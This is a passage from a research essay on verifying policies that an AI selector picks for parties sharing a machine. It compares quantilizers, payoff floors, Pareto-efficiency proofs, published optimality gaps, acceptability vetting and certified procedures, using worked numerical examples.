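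Suppose the base distribution gives each of the shared machine's three policies an equal probability, the score is the total payoff, and q is 1/2. The quantilizer then picks fast-then-repair with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Its expected payoffs are about (7.33, 4), which fast-then-repair dominates. A quantilizer gives up some efficiency to limit the harm from errors in the model. It doesn't prevent favouritism, though, because whoever chooses the base distribution can put more weight on policies that favour A.

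Floors can also limit the damage when the selector does maximise. If B has a floor of 3 in the earlier example, where the model overstates A's reward for running a worn machine, the policy with the highest apparent total is a lottery that picks fast-then-run-on with probability 1/4 and fast-then-repair with probability 3/4. This lottery appears to be worth (9.25, 3) but is really worth (8.5, 3), so the error lowers the true total by only half a unit, and B's floor still holds.

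However, the optimiser gives B exactly its floor of 3. If the model also overstated the value of a repair to B, even slightly, B would fall below that floor, whereas fast-then-repair gives B 4, which leaves room for the error. A selector who maximises within constraints should therefore use pessimistic figures when proving that the constraints are met. This protects against errors the parties can anticipate, but not against a kind of harm that nobody included in the model.

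### The case for efficiency proofs

With floors of 4 and 3, the selector can give A anything from 4 to 8.5, even without a tolerance. The parties can narrow this range by raising the floors, but only up to a point. Floors of 6.5 and 5 are possible, while floors of 7 and 5 are not. Showing that the second pair is impossible requires an upper bound on what every policy can achieve, which is the same kind of bound that an efficiency proof uses. If B doesn't know what the machine can do, it also can't tell whether a floor of 3 is generous or poor.

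Parties might also refuse to share a system they suspect of treating them badly. The 2022 design depended on persuading a large enough coalition that switching would benefit all its members. Similarly, in the thesis, ARIA expected competing countries and companies to cooperate if guaranteed systems could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

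In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In experiments, people often turn down money because they consider their share too small. This counts against the reply that each party needs only to do better than it would without an agreement, which a floor at the disagreement point can ensure. Companies and governments may be less willing to give up gains for fairness, but designing a shared system on that assumption would be risky.

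This is an argument for proving that the selector followed the agreed bargaining rule, not just that the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal. A proof that "always slow" is Pareto-optimal would not reassure A, which gets only its fallback under that policy.

The direct argument for Pareto optimality is that a wasteful policy forgoes gains that at least one party could have had without making the other worse off. Comparing the policy with existing operations can hide this loss. Suppose A and B currently have only their fallbacks, worth (2, 0). The even lottery, worth (6, 4), improves on this for both, but fast-then-repair dominates it. The thesis's 5% threshold shows that a wasteful system could still be worth adopting, but not that the parties should accept the waste once they have adopted it.

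Another commenter on the 2022 post had thought about how a bargaining solver should work but considered it less important than solving the core of alignment first. Researchers who can't yet stop a system from causing a catastrophe have good reason to work on that before working on how to divide its benefits. But once several parties are about to share a working system, they can't put off choosing a policy, and somebody will decide how much each of them gets.

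### Floors with a published gap

The selector could prove the floors and publish an optimality gap without having to close it. With weights (2, 3), the lottery worth (4, 6) scores 26, and the value function gives a proven limit of 28. The gap of 2 means that B could gain at most 0.67 without A losing anything, and A could gain at most 1 without B losing anything. A and B could then decide whether such gains justify a longer search.

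This arrangement also allows more caution about the floors than about the gap. The selector can prove the floors for every model in a pessimistic set and calculate the gap from the best available estimates. If those estimates are wrong, the published gap may be wrong too, but the floors still hold as long as the true model is in the set. The certificate should list the assumptions behind each claim.

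A small gap still doesn't rule out favouritism, since the policy "always slow" has a gap of zero. The parties could ask the selector to publish the highest payoff each could receive within the floors, here 8.5 for A and 6.67 for B, to compare with its own payoff. They also shouldn't reward the selector for a small gap, because that would restore the pressure to choose policies whose payoffs the model overestimates.

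### Efficiency among vetted policies

The parties could instead remove policies they don't trust and require efficiency only among the rest. If engineers have tested each remaining policy on the real machine, the selector is less likely to choose one that scores well only because of an error in the model. But vetting may also remove good policies, such as fast-then-repair.

Markus Brill's ARIA-funded project, ASPAI (Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems), has developed rules that could guide the vetting. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Their rules return a set of acceptable options, which may be empty, and leave the final choice for later. The rules may exclude an option because too few people accept it, because a minority objects strongly, or because another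 option is clearly better.

Under their basic rule for protecting minorities, a group that makes up 30% of the population can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer the same set of other options, which must be more than 70% of the menu. For a group with half the population, that set must be more than 50% of the menu. On the shared machine, A and B each count as half. If A's minimum is 4 and B's is 3, B can block fast-then-run-on because it prefers both other policies, and A can block always slow for the same reason. Only fast-then-repair is left.

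Suppose we add the even lottery, worth (6, 4), to the menu. Both parties find it acceptable, so neither can block it. The rule about clearly better options doesn't remove it either, because Dong and colleagues treat all options that everyone accepts as equally admissible. The vetted set then contains both the lottery and fast-then-repair, which dominates it. Comparing their payoff vectors would be enough to eliminate the lottery, so an efficiency proof can rule out options that remain even after careful vetting.

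Their rules also make exclusions easier to challenge, because they can identify the group responsible for each option that a minority blocks. This would help if a selector claimed that somebody had objected to fast-then-repair, but it wouldn't reveal that the selector had left fast-then-repair off the original menu. The parties therefore need the right to add options before vetting begins.

Experiments suggest that acceptability rules often allow options that are clearly worse than others. One dataset contained 319 groups of AI-generated answers to ethical questions. In 175 groups, everyone accepted at least one answer. Simple majority approval and three other rules also admitted answers that somebody had rejected, in 132 to 154 of those 175 groups depending on the rule. Adding a rule that compares options removed these answers. The study assumes that people report their preferences truthfully,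 but they may not if their reports decide what a powerful system is allowed to do.

### Certifying the procedure

If the parties can't get a proof of efficiency, they can at least ask for proof that the selector followed an agreed procedure. ARIA's thesis considers a version of this idea, in which certificates record the steps of a randomised algorithm. A checker could then confirm the steps and that the random numbers came from a public source.

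Such a certificate suits a quantilizer. A quantilizer's output isn't meant to be optimal, so the useful claim is that the quantilizer drew the policy fairly from the top fraction of the agreed distribution. The certificate could also cover a solver run with fixed settings on a problem too large for a tight dual bound.

But a selector can follow a bad procedure perfectly. On the shared machine, the algorithm for unanimous acceptance returns (4, 6) or (7, 3) when its menu starts with the wrong policy, and a record of its steps would show that it ran correctly. Setting the menu order before anyone reveals their preferences would make it harder to favour a particular party, but the result could still be wasteful. The parties would have to test the procedure itself on examples where they know the best outcome.

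A published gap gives the parties more information about the policy they are getting than a record of the procedure does, so the gap should take priority wherever the selector can calculate one. The record is more useful as an addition, to show how the selector chose among policies with the same gap.

### The missing complete system

A system that certified a bargained AI policy from end to end would have to connect the parties' stated rewards and fallbacks, a world model, an agreed rule, a proof that the policy satisfies the rule, a trusted checker, and evidence that the controller runs the certified policy. The 2022 architecture, which is only a design, connects the parties' wishes to a bargaining solver and a deployed policy but doesn't include a certificate for the bargain.

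Each working tool covers a separate part of the problem. The formally verified checker for MDPs handles one objective at a time, the experiments with Baier and colleagues' certificates didn't test claims of Pareto optimality, and the zero-knowledge compiler Otti doesn't check whether its committed inputs are accurate. The two methods for finding acceptable options start from a fixed list and don't model how a controller's actions affect later states.

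None of these projects certifies a bargained AI policy from end to end. For a small MDP that allows lotteries, the mathematics already exists, and a demonstration would mainly require engineers to join the parts and prove that the translations between them are correct. This modest test would show how much work an efficiency proof adds to proving the floors.
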